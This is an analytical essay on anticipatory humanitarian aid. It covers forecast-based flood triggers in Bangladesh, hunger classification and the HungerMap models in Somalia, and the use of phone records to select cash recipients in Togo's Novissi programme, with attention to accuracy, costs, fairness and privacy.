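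Smaller rivers give less warning. On 28 April 2026 Bangladesh's forecasting centre reported that water at Moulavibazar, in the low-lying northeast, was already high enough to cover the fields. Several organisations started their programmes that day, once the trigger in a draft national plan had been confirmed. WFP used a higher trigger, based on river levels that have severely damaged both farmland and homes in the past. It activated its plan on 29 April, with forecasts showing the river passing that level by more than a metre on 30 April. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation* (2026) reports support for 122,290 people. The cash could still help them protect their homes and belongings, but it came too late to save crops in the flooded fields.

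A GiveDirectly pilot in Mozambique could not respond in the villages that a flood hit hardest. It still paid people who are regularly exposed to floods, 90% of whom had lived through a significant one in the previous year. GiveDirectly concluded that it needed more freedom to choose where to respond and more than one forecast trigger, since heavy rain can flood a village even when the river stays within its banks. Residents also said that a few days' notice did not give them enough time to make full use of the cash.

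### How likely a flood has to be

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a flood, but they can't tell an agency what probability is high enough to act on. A standard rule compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would prevent:

act if p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C ÷ L

Here p is the probability of the flood, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would avoid if the flood came. With a cost of 1 and an avoidable loss of 4, the trigger is 25%. At that probability, four activations cost 4 in total and avoid a loss of 4 on average, because a flood follows one in four of them. Up to three false alarms per hit can therefore be worth accepting. In practice there should be fewer, because many activations will happen when the forecast probability is well above 25%.

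Every term in the formula depends on choices that people have to make. The table changes one assumption at a time in the same example, using illustrative numbers.

| Assumption | Trigger | False alarms per hit at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 1, avoidable loss 4 | 25% | 3 |
| Cash sent in a false alarm is still worth half its cost | 14% | 6 |
| Relief sent after the flood would cost the same and avoid half the loss | 33% | 2 |
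| Acting now also uses up help worth 1 that a later flood would need | 50% | 1 |

A false alarm wastes less money when the aid is cash. If WFP sends $53 to a poor family and no flood comes, the family still has the $53, whereas most of the money spent sending sandbags to a river that stays low is lost. Pople and colleagues make this argument, which justifies a lower trigger for cash than for most other kinds of aid. But a payment can also use up the fund. CERF guaranteed only one automatic payout for Bangladesh in two years, so a false alarm in the first year could have left families without guaranteed help in the second. Which consideration matters more depends on the size of the fund and on how poor the recipients are in an ordinary year.

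The avoidable loss is even harder to estimate. It includes only the damage that the aid can prevent, and if relief would arrive a month later anyway, only the extra benefit of being early counts, which the randomised trials suggest is modest. Estimating the loss also means measuring a child's missed meals, a drowned goat and a death on one scale. The designers of the Jamuna scheme avoided some of this by defining a severe flood directly, as one of a size expected once in five years. They set the threshold for its impact at 40% of the population affected or 20% of household assets damaged. These thresholds are value judgements too, since a family that loses everything in a smaller flood gets no help from the scheme.

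The rule works only if floods follow 25% forecasts about a quarter of the time. This is hard to check for rare events, because twenty years of records contain about four floods of the size the Jamuna scheme was designed for. The five-day forecast used for activation also gives a single water level rather than a probability, so designers have to estimate the probability from how often such forecasts were right in the past.

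The same reasoning suggests that readiness should have a much lower trigger than payment, because it costs much less. The international Red Cross federation (IFRC) allots 15,059 Swiss francs to readiness, 6% of the total, and 234,803 to the actions that follow, according to *Bangladesh*, its summary of a flood protocol for the Jamuna. The UN plan nevertheless required a probability above 50% before readiness could begin. That was probably too high, given how many past activations would have come with no readiness alarm, though a lower figure would mean more phone calls to families about money that never arrives.

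### Six months in Turkana

The rule deals with the cost of sending money, but a scheme costs money even when it sends none. In Turkana, in northern Kenya, an eight-person team from the aid organisation International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing for a drought or flood. The team studied whether a scheme was feasible and what people needed, registered 1,300 households and followed the government's forecasts. The forecasts never reached the trigger, no disaster came, and the households received nothing. The programme still cost about $112,000, according to Labeille and Kirby.

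This can easily sound like a scandal, because the money comes to $86 for each registered household, more than WFP paid families in Bangladesh in 2020 or 2024. If the team had handed it out, 1,300 poor families would have been better off that year, regardless of the weather.

The scheme worked as intended, because no disaster came and no emergency cash went out. The $112,000 paid for cover, like a fire insurance premium, which isn't wasted if the house doesn't burn down. One season without a disaster is too little evidence to judge whether the cover was worth that amount.

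The cost per household depends heavily on how much of the preparation the team can reuse. If a drought severe enough to reach the trigger came once in five years and the team had to start from scratch each year, preparation would cost $560,000 per activation, or about $430 per household, which is very hard to justify for a small cash grant. If the team could keep the lists and agreements up to date for a fifth of the original cost each year, the figure would fall to about $155 per household. Spreading the fixed work over many more people would reduce it further. A programme can also wait until a long-range forecast shows a likely hazard before it spends much, which Labeille and Kirby describe as the lean version of anticipatory action. On these figures, a scheme for 1,300 households looks too small to support a standing team of eight, but a reasonable first step towards a larger scheme.

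CERF reported that the 2020 activation in Bangladesh had about half the operational cost of the 2019 flood response. This comparison of two flood years leaves out what a scheme spends in seasons when it is not activated. A fair estimate would spread that cost over the activations.

The preparation cost should not influence the trigger, however. Once the team has spent $112,000, the money is gone whether or not cash goes out. Staff may still feel pressure to justify the spending, and a manager facing sceptical donors could be tempted to lower the trigger until it releases cash. That would add false alarms without reducing the preparation cost.

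### Automatic release or a last-minute decision

The strongest reason to make payment automatic is that officials who can choose when to pay tend to wait. Sending money before a flood that never comes is an obvious mistake, but they can always defend waiting for one more forecast. Forecasters issued increasingly serious warnings for 11 months before the UN declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011, and most of the international response came only after the declaration. A fixed trigger also discourages the kind of bargaining that may have happened in Malawi.

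However, a trigger responds only to the data its designers chose. If heavy rain floods a village far from the gauge, the trigger won't release the money, and a local official who can see the flood may have no way to release it either.

These arguments concern two different powers, and the case for letting staff release a payment is much stronger than the case for letting them block one. Letting staff block payments would slow every activation, because someone would have to approve it first. The power to release money would be used only when the trigger had not been reached, so it couldn't delay aid to the people affected, who would otherwise get nothing. Its main drawbacks are that the fund would need a reserve and that every near miss would bring requests.

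Existing schemes mostly keep human discretion out of the trigger. Under the 2020 UN plan, CERF would send its approval letters as soon as the readiness trigger was reached, with "no time or opportunity to make any changes" to the projects. The UN's senior official in Bangladesh could then call a meeting, but its purpose was to coordinate with the government. Any second payout was to be considered "on a case-by-case basis", and agencies could still apply to CERF for ordinary emergency funding. If the trigger had missed an event, agencies would therefore have had to rely on the slower system that the scheme was meant to improve on.

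Other schemes work similarly. The Red Cross protocol for the Jamuna allocates its money automatically when the forecast reaches the trigger. The UN's cyclone plan for Bangladesh, described on ReliefWeb, uses forecasts and triggers to "automatically enable" actions the agencies have already agreed. In the 2026 flash floods, WFP checked rainfall forecasts as well as river levels before it paid, to reduce the risk of a false alarm. African Risk Capacity's rule for droughts that its model misses is closer to an override in favour of payment, but its target is four weeks.

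A four-week wait may be tolerable after a failed harvest, but it is too long to help before a flood. An override for floods would need a named person with authority to release money, a short list of accepted evidence (such as a second gauge or a satellite image), and a deadline measured in hours. In Moulavibazar, a one-day review would have used up half the time between the 28 April bulletin and the predicted high water.

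## Somalia: hunger forecasts that decide which districts get food

A trigger like the one on the Jamuna determines whether any money is released. In Somalia, hunger is nearly always severe enough to justify aid, so forecasts matter mainly for deciding where to send food when there is too little for everyone in need. About 6 million Somalis, three in ten, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse between April and June 2026. In August UN News reported that WFP could reach only one in ten of the people in need.

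### Expert committees and HungerMap Live

The main international system for rating hunger, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), was set up in 2004. It grew out of relief work in Somalia, where aid groups didn't have enough food for everyone and had no consistent way to tell who was closest to starving. Nicholas Haan, an American working on the UN's aid effort, proposed classifying hunger from evidence and having foreign experts and Somali leaders agree on the result, as Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024) reported for Reuters. Funders now use the IPC to allocate more than $6 billion of aid a year.

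For each area, a committee of analysts looks at what people eat, how many children are malnourished, food prices, rainfall and local conditions. It then estimates how many people are in each of five phases: minimal (Phase 1), stressed (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) and famine (5). The area gets the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. If 14% are in Phase 3 and 8% are in Phase 4, 22% are in Phase 3 or worse, so the area is in Phase 3.

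Famine has stricter conditions. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and hunger and disease must be killing at least two people in every 10,000 each day. The Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, checks any such finding.

The committees also project phases for the coming months, as does the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET). FEWS NET uses a comparable five-phase scale, but its own analysts build the scenarios, whereas the IPC seeks consensus among agencies.

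WFP's online platform, HungerMap Live, relies more on models. The first version, from January 2020, used machine learning to estimate current hunger where survey data were lacking, but could do little to predict future crises. The April 2026 version covers more than 50 countries and forecasts food needs in 16 "hunger hotspots", where some people already face catastrophic hunger. Google supported the predictive modelling. The platform combines the work of over 300 WFP analysts with official statistics and data on climate, markets, farming and the economy. It also includes the IPC's own ratings, so agreement between the map and the committees is weak evidence that either is right.

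WFP gave no accuracy figures for the forecasts when it announced the new version. It claimed that each dollar it spends on anticipatory action saves at least seven, but that figure is about the value of early aid and doesn't help anyone judge how often the map is wrong.

### What hunger models predict well

Better evidence on similar models comes from *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes staff of the IPC, OCHA and the World Bank, assembled monthly data for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024 and built models to forecast IPC and FEWS NET phases three, six and nine months ahead. They always trained the models on earlier months and tested them on later ones.

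They compared the models with a naive forecast that each area would stay in its last known phase. This forecast is hard to beat because many areas seldom change phase. Both of the main models were better than the naive forecast at predicting whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse, in areas whose phase had changed over time. Across all areas, one of them was not significantly better on the FEWS NET data.

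Machefer and colleagues use a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more crises and raises fewer false alarms. A model with no skill scores about the same as the share of cases that are crises, so scores can't be compared directly when that share differs. For Afghanistan, the score was 0.963 on IPC data, where 90.7% of cases were crises, and 0.404 on FEWS NET data, where 29.3% were. The gain over no skill was therefore about 0.06 on the IPC data and 0.11 on the FEWS NET data, even though the FEWS NET score was much lower.

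The models could not reliably forecast Phase 4 or worse, or a deterioration into crisis. Such cases were rare, making up less than 5% of the data in half of the test periods. This is a serious weakness in Somalia, where many districts are already in Phase 3 and WFP needs to know which will get much worse. Patrick Brock, a data scientist at the joint displacement data centre of the World Bank and the UN refugee agency, likewise said in Khaleej Times' *UAE focusing on building AI system to predict, prevent humanitarian crises* (2026) that medium-term crisis forecasts tend to be conservative and "can't predict acute shocks".

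Human analysts have trouble with shocks too. In May 2026, after the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up prices, the IPC raised its projection of the number of people in Somalia in Phase 3 or worse by about 509,000 (Somalia National Bureau of Statistics, 2026).

WFP also uses HungerMap to help explain why hunger is rising and to choose between giving cash and treating malnutrition. This is riskier than using it to rank places, because a good predictor of hunger may not be a cause of it. In the tests by Machefer and colleagues, local food price levels contributed most to the forecasts but had no detectable effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. Outbreaks of conflict contributed least, yet raised that chance by an estimated 2 to 5 percentage points. These estimates could be wrong if the team missed some other influence, but they are a good reason not to choose the type of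 aid from a model's list of top predictors.

### Burhakaba in 2022 and 2026

Burhakaba is a farming and herding district about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu, with around 200,000 people. The IPC's Somali committee had rated rural Burhakaba, neighbouring Baidoa and the displaced people in Baidoa town as Phase 4, and expected famine in all three by the end of 2022. In August 2022 it asked the Famine Review Committee to check this finding.

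The review panel agreed, though its report included a minority report. On 5 September the analysts projected famine between October and December "in the absence of significant humanitarian assistance", according to the *Multi Partner Technical Release on Famine Projection in Bay Region of Somalia* (2022) from FSNAU, the unit that analyses food security in Somalia. FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Alert* (2022) explained that the projection assumed funding would allow only minimal food aid in the three areas in November and December. According to Agrilinks' *Famine Projected in Somalia*, the IPC had never before projected a famine without one already declared.

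Aid then grew. On 2 December the IPC Famine Review Committee (2022) endorsed a Phase 4 rating for October to December, and nobody declared a famine.

The district came close to famine again in 2026. In April 37.1% of young children there were acutely malnourished, above the malnutrition threshold for famine. In May IPC's *Poor Rains, Rising Prices, Conflict and Flood Risk* (2026) identified Burhakaba as the one place in Somalia at risk of famine. This was a weaker warning than the 2022 projection, because a projection describes what analysts consider most likely and a "risk of famine" describes a plausible worst case. In the worst case described in FSNAU's *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses Key Findings and Recommendations* (2026), the April to June rains would fail, food prices would keep rising sharply and agencies would not scale up aid to the most vulnerable. The aid assumption was realistic,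 since donors had funded only 15% of the humanitarian response, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council.

According to UN News, WFP staff used HungerMap's AI tools to identify the district's urgent need. WFP then gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's analysis in Somalia, said, "We knew it prior." By August the share of malnourished children had fallen to 22.6%, a level FSNAU still rates as critical.

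It's hard to tell how much the map added. Burhakaba had been on the edge of famine four years earlier, the IPC had published its warning in May, and the government's statistics bureau listed the district among the ten most at risk in June. UN News gives no date for the HungerMap alert. WFP could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing when the platform first flagged Burhakaba and where the agency had planned to send the food before that.

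### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

Checking whether famine came is not enough to judge the 2022 projection. The analysts predicted what would happen with little aid, but more aid arrived, and no one can observe what would have happened in Burhakaba without it. If the assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong", says Hope Michelson, an economist at the University of Illinois who has studied the IPC, in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*.

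Suppose one team of forecasters warns of famine in ten districts. Eight of them would have famine without aid, and aid prevents six of these famines, so two occur. Another team also warns of famine in ten districts, but only two are in danger, and aid prevents neither famine. Both teams have a record of two famines from ten warnings, although the first was right about eight districts and the second about only two.

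This ambiguity can protect bad forecasters, because an agency can claim it prevented any predicted famine that doesn't happen. It can also mislead a model during training. If aid has usually followed severe drought, the historical data will show severe drought followed by moderate hunger. A model trained on that data may underestimate the danger in a year when aid money runs out. After the aid cuts of 2025, models could well be making this error now.

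The improvement in Burhakaba in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Food aid may have caused it, but WFP's food reached only about a quarter of the district's population. April also comes at the end of the long dry season, so some of the improvement by August may have been seasonal.

Evaluators can still learn a good deal, most easily by recording the conditions attached to each forecast and checking them separately. Food aid doesn't change the rainfall, so they can judge a rainfall assumption whatever WFP does. They can also check whether funding was as low as the analysts expected. If funding was higher, they should mark the famine projection as untested rather than successful. To check ratings of current hunger, a second survey team could visit the same district within days, before new aid has had time to change much.

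Evaluators can also compare districts that had similar forecasts but received very different amounts of aid. Underfunding has probably created many such pairs, but the districts in a pair often differ in other ways. For example, the fighting that kept aid out of one may also have raised its food prices. When two districts are nearly tied and the budget covers only one, choosing by lottery would give a cleaner comparison, though it would be indefensible if either district were on the edge of famine.

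It would also help if forecasters published every prediction in advance. In *CERES*, Pedersen (2026) promises to do this for a Norwegian company's automated hunger-warning system and to check each prediction publicly. Pedersen acknowledges that the system has yet to demonstrate its goal of good calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Public records make failures harder to forget, but they can't show what would have happened without aid.

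### How committees judge the 20% line

The expert committees, which an agency might prefer given these problems with models, also make mistakes, and their mistakes seem to lean in one direction. In 2021 the IPC asked for an evaluation of its system. Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis, Michelson and Chungmann Kim carried it out and published the main findings in the journal *Nature Food*.

The researchers first held about 20 interviews at organisations that use the ratings, where people tended to assume that the IPC exaggerates hunger. They then examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries. They found a cluster of areas with just under 20% of people in Phase 3 or worse. If committees simply followed the data, there should be about as many areas with 21% as with 19%. Committees were more likely to put an area just below the 20% line when the indicators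 contradicted each other, and the pattern appeared in several countries with different levels of hunger.

A small change in the estimate near this line can change a whole district's classification. In a district of 200,000 people, a committee that lowers its estimate from 21% (42,000 people) to 19% (38,000) moves the district from Phase 3 to Phase 2, which weakens its claim to urgent aid.

The researchers also used the data available to the committees to make their own estimate, which put 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse. The IPC had counted 226.9 million, which is 66.2 million (23%) fewer. Baylis thinks the committees fear accusations of exaggeration and "when in doubt, they undercount".

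The clustering is stronger evidence than the total of 66 million. That total depends on how the researchers combined indicators that often conflict, and there is no true count to compare it with. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* reports that correlations between the indicators used in IPC assessments are generally very low, even when they measure similar things. A committee may also have good reason to lower its estimate because it knows something the indicators miss, such as a recent food delivery.

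Rose and Collins (2025) found a gap in the same direction in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, a WFP-commissioned study that compared IPC results with an algorithm WFP uses to classify individual households. Across 22 datasets from 11 countries, the algorithm generally found more hunger than the IPC, which Rose and Collins also attributed to the IPC's cautious search for consensus. They still recommended using IPC figures for official totals wherever they exist and accepting that the two methods will differ.

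*The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026) partly defends the committees, arguing that their ratings are most useful to people who understand the process and its safeguards. Lentz and her colleagues don't want to replace the committees with automation either, but they think machine learning could improve the data and modelling. Kim now works in the IPC's support unit and is one of Machefer's co-authors.

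The undercount carries over to models trained on IPC phases, because those phases reflect the committees' caution. A model that matched the committees perfectly would repeat their undercount and still get an excellent score, because it would be scored against the same phases.

### Food for one person in ten

Even if every rating were correct, WFP would still have to make most of the decision about who gets food. It could help one in ten of 6 million people, or 600,000, but 1.9 million Somalis were in Phase 4. If all the aid went to people in Phase 4, more than two-thirds of them would still get none.

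Besides severity, agencies consider how many people they would reach, whether staff can get there safely and what delivery costs. The table shows what $1.2 million might achieve in three invented districts.

| District | People in need | Cost per person | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a main road | 60,000 in Phase 3 | $40 | 30,000 |
| Remote | 15,000 in Phase 4 | $120 | 10,000 |
| Partly under an armed group | 20,000 in Phase 4, with a risk of famine | $80, and half the food never arrives | 7,500 |

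If WFP chooses the remote district over the one on the main road, it values help for one person in Phase 4 at least as much as help for three people in Phase 3. Choosing the district under the armed group raises that ratio to four to one, and the missing food may feed fighters. A better forecast would improve the figures for people in need, but the ratio is a moral judgement. If WFP doesn't state a ratio, its staff will still apply one, probably a different one in each office.

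The IPC's 20% rule can also give a less urgent rating to an area with more people in crisis. A city of 500,000 with 15% of its people in Phase 3 has 75,000 people in crisis and a rating no worse than Phase 2. A rural district of 50,000 with 30% in Phase 3 has 15,000 people in crisis and gets the more urgent rating. An agency that funds the worst-rated areas first would fund the district before the city, even though the city has five times as many people in crisis.

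The UN tried a more automatic approach to Somali funding in 2018. A research fellow at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of OCHA, spent two months testing whether a model could predict how much money each district would need. The fellow trained two models on spending in every Somali district in each harvest season from 2011 to 2017, along with data on hunger, violence, prices and infrastructure, and compared their predictions for 2017 and 2018 with what the UN had spent.

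The results looked promising for about six months ahead and became much noisier after that. But the models predicted spending rather than need. In 2017 spending was most concentrated around Mogadishu, and the fellow noted that some districts in great need might be getting little money because of bad roads or violence. A model trained on those decisions would tend to give such districts little again. The fellow acknowledged that it could repeat past mistakes and described the work as a first step.

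The records were also poor. Some listed the same project in several places, and others counted a district's entire population as having received aid. Over 650 of the roughly 800 lines of code only cleaned and rearranged data. As a long-term step, the fellow recommended studying what spending achieves. That seems right, because an agency can't work out from records of past spending where more money would do the most good.

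### When the surveys stop

Both committees and models depend on people who visit households and markets, and fewer people now do this work. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, after the US government paused foreign aid, and the interruption lasted through June. According to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*, only one of FEWS NET's three regular rounds of analysis fed into the bank's preliminary estimate of hunger in 2025. WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could support the March 2026 assessments with newly collected data.

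FEWS NET has since resumed work, but the assessments it missed have left a gap in the record. In June 2026 it warned that several areas of southern Somalia faced a risk of famine if flooding was extreme.

The interruption immediately removes an area's latest rating from a model's inputs. Machefer and colleagues tested the effect of losing past ratings by removing them from the inputs of models that can handle missing values. Performance fell by at most 7 percentage points, so a model may still be useful in a district that nobody has assessed recently. However, their data end in May 2024, before the interruption, and they excluded cases missing more than a fifth of the inputs. The models had also trained on plenty of past ratings.

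A longer gap in the ratings would do more damage. Without new ratings, a model can't be updated when an old pattern changes. ARC's software, for example, still based its estimates on a type of maize that many Malawian farmers had stopped planting. Staff also have nothing to check the forecasts against, so a model can get steadily worse while the map looks as detailed as before. Phone records are unlikely to replace the ratings, since they predicted food insecurity poorly in Togo.

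The missing places are not a random sample either, because fighting keeps survey teams out of some of the hungriest areas. Masri and colleagues also found that governments and rebels had obstructed the IPC's work to avoid a famine declaration. The forecasts may fail in places that staff cannot visit, even while average accuracy stays high across the districts they can. WFP could at least show the date of the last field survey beside each district's forecast, so that whoever allocates the food can see which forecasts are based on recent visits.

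## Togo: cash allocated by phone records

Hunger forecasts help WFP choose which districts in Somalia receive aid. In 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used a model to select individual recipients. The model estimated how poor people were from the way they used their phones, and the government sent cash to the people estimated to be poorest.

The programme, called Novissi after the Ewe word for solidarity, had begun that April as relief for people who couldn't work under the COVID-19 lockdown. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. Officials therefore used the voter roll, which listed each voter's home area and occupation. Informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital, could apply by phone, and about 510,000 people received payments. Women got $22.50 a month and men $20, for three months.

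The government then wanted to extend Novissi to the rural poor. The voter roll was little help, because occupation doesn't show who is poorest in a village where nearly everyone farms.

### From a satellite map to a mobile payment

In the rural phase, the government, with GiveDirectly as its partner, aimed to reach the poorest areas and, within them, the poorest people. A team of economists helped design the selection method and wrote the main evaluation, so the best evidence on Novissi comes from people with a stake in the program. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the selection worked.

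1. Other researchers had already published estimates of the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. They had trained a model to predict wealth from satellite images, using household surveys from neighbouring countries. The economists averaged these estimates to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units.
2. The government chose the 100 poorest cantons. It settled on that number to concentrate on the poorest villages without favouring a few regions too heavily.
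3. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute phoned people whose call records suggested that they lived in those cantons. About 35% of those selected completed the 40-minute interview, which left 8,915 usable responses.
4. Togo's two mobile operators supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money transactions. The economists turned these into roughly 1,000 measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts and the places where calls were made. They then trained a model to predict the living standards of the people interviewed. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the trees before it.
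5. The model scored every subscriber who had made a call or sent a text between March and September. Residents of the 100 cantons applied with a voter ID through a menu that works on basic phones. The programme had enough money for 29% of applicants, so the budget set the cut-off.
6. From November, the operators paid the successful applicants by mobile money.

Location contributed most to the scores. Predictions based only on where people made their calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the living-standard measure used in training, compared with 0.41 for predictions based on all the phone data (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Calls at night and the use of mobile data and mobile money also contributed.

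### Who the phone scores reached

Aiken and colleagues evaluated the method by simulating different ways of choosing 29% of the people in the phone survey and counting how many of the poorest 29% each way missed.

| Who is paid first | Exclusion error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People with the lowest phone-based scores | 53% | 0.70 |
| Workers in the poorest occupation, farming | 59% | 0.61 |
| Residents of the poorest prefectures | 61% | 0.64 |
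| Residents of the poorest cantons | 67% | 0.59 |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 0.57 |
| People drawn by lottery | 70% | 0.50 |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 0.45 |

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the quality of a ranking across all possible budgets, from paying nobody to paying everybody. The curve plots the share of poor people who would receive money at each budget against the share of non-poor people who would. A lottery scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With a fixed poverty line, the AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen poor person ranks as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor person. Aiken and colleagues move the poverty line along with the budget, so their figure of 0.70 only approximates that chance.

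Of every 100 people in the poorest group, the phone model would reach 47, the best geographic method 39 and a lottery 30. The model was clearly the best option tested, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between a lottery and perfect selection. Its inclusion error, the share of people selected who were outside the poorest group, was 53%, but few of those people were well off. By the same measure of living standards, 76% of everyone surveyed was below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day.

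The comparison is unfair because the government designed the informal-worker rule to reach people who lost work in the lockdown, but the evaluation measured how many long-term poor people it reached.

Choosing whole prefectures worked better than choosing cantons, which is also odd, since Togo has only 40 prefectures and a finer map should separate rich and poor places better. One likely reason is that the satellite estimates were too noisy at canton level. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, makes the general point that a map is useful only at the scale where its predictions are accurate, however detailed the images are. The government had used this same canton map to choose the 100 eligible areas, so some poor villages may have been excluded before anyone looked at a phone record.

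The phone model did worse than methods that need a full register of households. Togo had no such register, so Aiken and colleagues simulated these methods for a nationwide programme, using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019 that had recorded what families consumed. The phone model missed 50% of the poorest 29%, compared with 40% for a ten-question poverty scorecard and 37% for a proxy means test. The proxy means test was fitted and tested on the same survey, so a real one would probably have done worse.

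### A proxy checked against another proxy

The rural results are less certain than the headline figures suggest, because errors were counted against an estimate of living standards rather than a full record of consumption. Collecting that record in person took about three hours and covered more than 200 items, which was too much for a phone interview. The economists instead asked about assets and family members, and estimated each person's living standard with a proxy means test based on 12 traits. They trained the phone model to predict this estimate and then used the same estimate to count its errors. An exclusion error of 53% therefore means that the phone model missed 53% of the people ranked poorest by the proxy means test.

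The proxy means test explained about 48% of the variation in consumption in the national survey, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70. If phone scores are related to consumption only through the 12 traits, their correlation with actual consumption would be about 0.41 × 0.70, or 0.29. The correlation could be lower in villages, since a proxy means test fitted only to rural households explained 17% of the variation. It could also be higher than 0.29, because phone use may reflect things the 12 traits miss, such as money from a relative abroad.

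Aiken and colleagues had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but a new wave of COVID-19 forced them to postpone it indefinitely. They checked whether using a proxy means test instead of consumption had favoured their method. In the national data, the substitution made every method look more accurate but didn't substantially improve the phone model's position relative to the others. Using the rural proxy means test for the 100 cantons left most of the comparisons largely unchanged. These results make it fairly likely that phone records were the best option available to Togo in 2020, but how many truly poor people they missed remains uncertain.

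### People the model never ranked

The 53% also leaves out everyone who dropped out before the ranking. Applicants needed a phone, and in 2018 and 2019 only half of rural adults owned one (71% of men and 33% of women). Several people could apply through one phone if each had a separate SIM card and voter ID, so ownership figures overstate the exclusion somewhat. But the survey found that households that gave no phone number were poorer, consuming $1.75 per person a day compared with $2.56 for the rest.

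Applicants also had to be registered voters. Between 83% and 98% of adults were registered, a wide range because nobody knew exactly how many adults Togo had.

The rural programme lost more people at the application stage. About 245,000 subscribers tried to register. Excluding those from elsewhere, they made up roughly 40% of voters in the eligible cantons. Only 72% of those who tried succeeded. Applicants had to read and answer five questions on a phone menu, and the average registration took four attempts. About 154,000 people in the eligible cantons completed it, or 29% of the 528,562 voters there.

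Applicants also needed a SIM card that had been used between March and September, because the phone model could not score any others. Cards with no record of use in that period accounted for 27% of registrations. Some people had probably bought a new card to apply, and others may have registered relatives on a spare one.

These losses overlap, so multiplying all of them would exaggerate the total, but a rough estimate is possible for registered voters. The model selected 61% of the poorest survey respondents who had a voter ID and completed registration. If the poorest voters applied and succeeded at the same rates as everyone else, the model ranked about 29 in 100 of them, and about 18 in 100 received money. The true number was probably lower than 18, because the 61% comes only from people with usable phone records.

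Most of this loss came from decisions about applications and payments, and a geographic scheme run through the same phone menu would have had much of it too. WFP had a similar problem on the Jamuna that summer, when it left out families without a working bKash account. A more accurate model can't help people who are never ranked, so registering people in person, or accepting an alternative to the voter ID, might have done more for the poorest villagers than better scores. With a fixed budget, more applicants wouldn't increase the number of grants, but more of the grants could go to the people in greatest need.

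### Fairness, consent and appeals

Aiken and colleagues tested whether the phone scores disadvantaged any group, comparing people by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. For each group, they checked whether the share selected matched the share who were poor, and whether the model consistently ranked members as richer or poorer than they were.

The researchers found small differences between groups but no sign that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men, or that it caused large exclusion errors for any ethnic group. No method treated all groups exactly equally, and geographic selection produced the largest differences. These results are reassuring, but the test included only heads of household from the national survey who had phone records, so it doesn't cover the two-thirds of rural women who had no phone. A programme can be much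 harder for women to enter even if its scoring model treats men and women alike.

To protect privacy, the economists replaced each phone number with a code before analysing the records, and kept the data on secure university servers with limited access. They acknowledge that someone could still identify some people in the coded records, for example from a distinctive pattern of movement. They obtained survey respondents' consent before linking their answers to their phone records, but the consent procedure they describe covered only those respondents, while the model scored every active subscriber in the country.

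*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter procedure for a later programme in Bangladesh. Phone company staff ran the researchers' code and handed over only the resulting measures, without names or phone numbers, so the researchers never saw the raw call records. The survey answers were encrypted before the companies received them. This limits the damage from a leak or from misuse by the research team, but it leaves open the wider questions about refugees' data and who may see it.

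The account of Novissi doesn't describe a way for refused applicants to contest their scores. Appeals would be harder to design than for a proxy means test, because a farmer can't check 1,000 measures of her phone use as easily as a family can check what was recorded about its roof. To judge an appeal, staff would need separate evidence, such as a home visit or a short list of questions about assets. Missing scores are much easier to deal with. If an applicant had no score because her SIM card had no record, the programme could have told her so and let her use an older card or answer a few questions instead.

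### Eighteen months later

Togo trained its model just before the payments began, which is the best case because incomes and phone use change over time. To measure the effect of these changes, Aiken and colleagues tested how well a model trained on the 2018–19 survey would have selected people in 2020, first using current phone records and then using old ones.

When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who belonged to the poorest 29% (the precision) fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, or 10–14% of its original value. An up-to-date model had beaten choosing by prefecture by only 8 points, so an ageing model would lose most of that advantage. With the old records, 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey also had no score, because they had not been on the network in 2019.

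Ageing may not explain the whole loss. The older survey covered the entire country in person, while the newer one reached poor rural cantons by phone. A model trained on one group may do badly on the other even if both surveys took place in the same month. The combined figure is still useful because any agency that reuses an old national model in a new place would face both problems.

There is better evidence on how proxy means tests become less accurate as they age. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) followed the same households through repeated surveys in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. According to a preliminary draft of the paper, the error rate of a programme for the poorest 30% starts at about 37% and rises by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. The yearly rise ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda.

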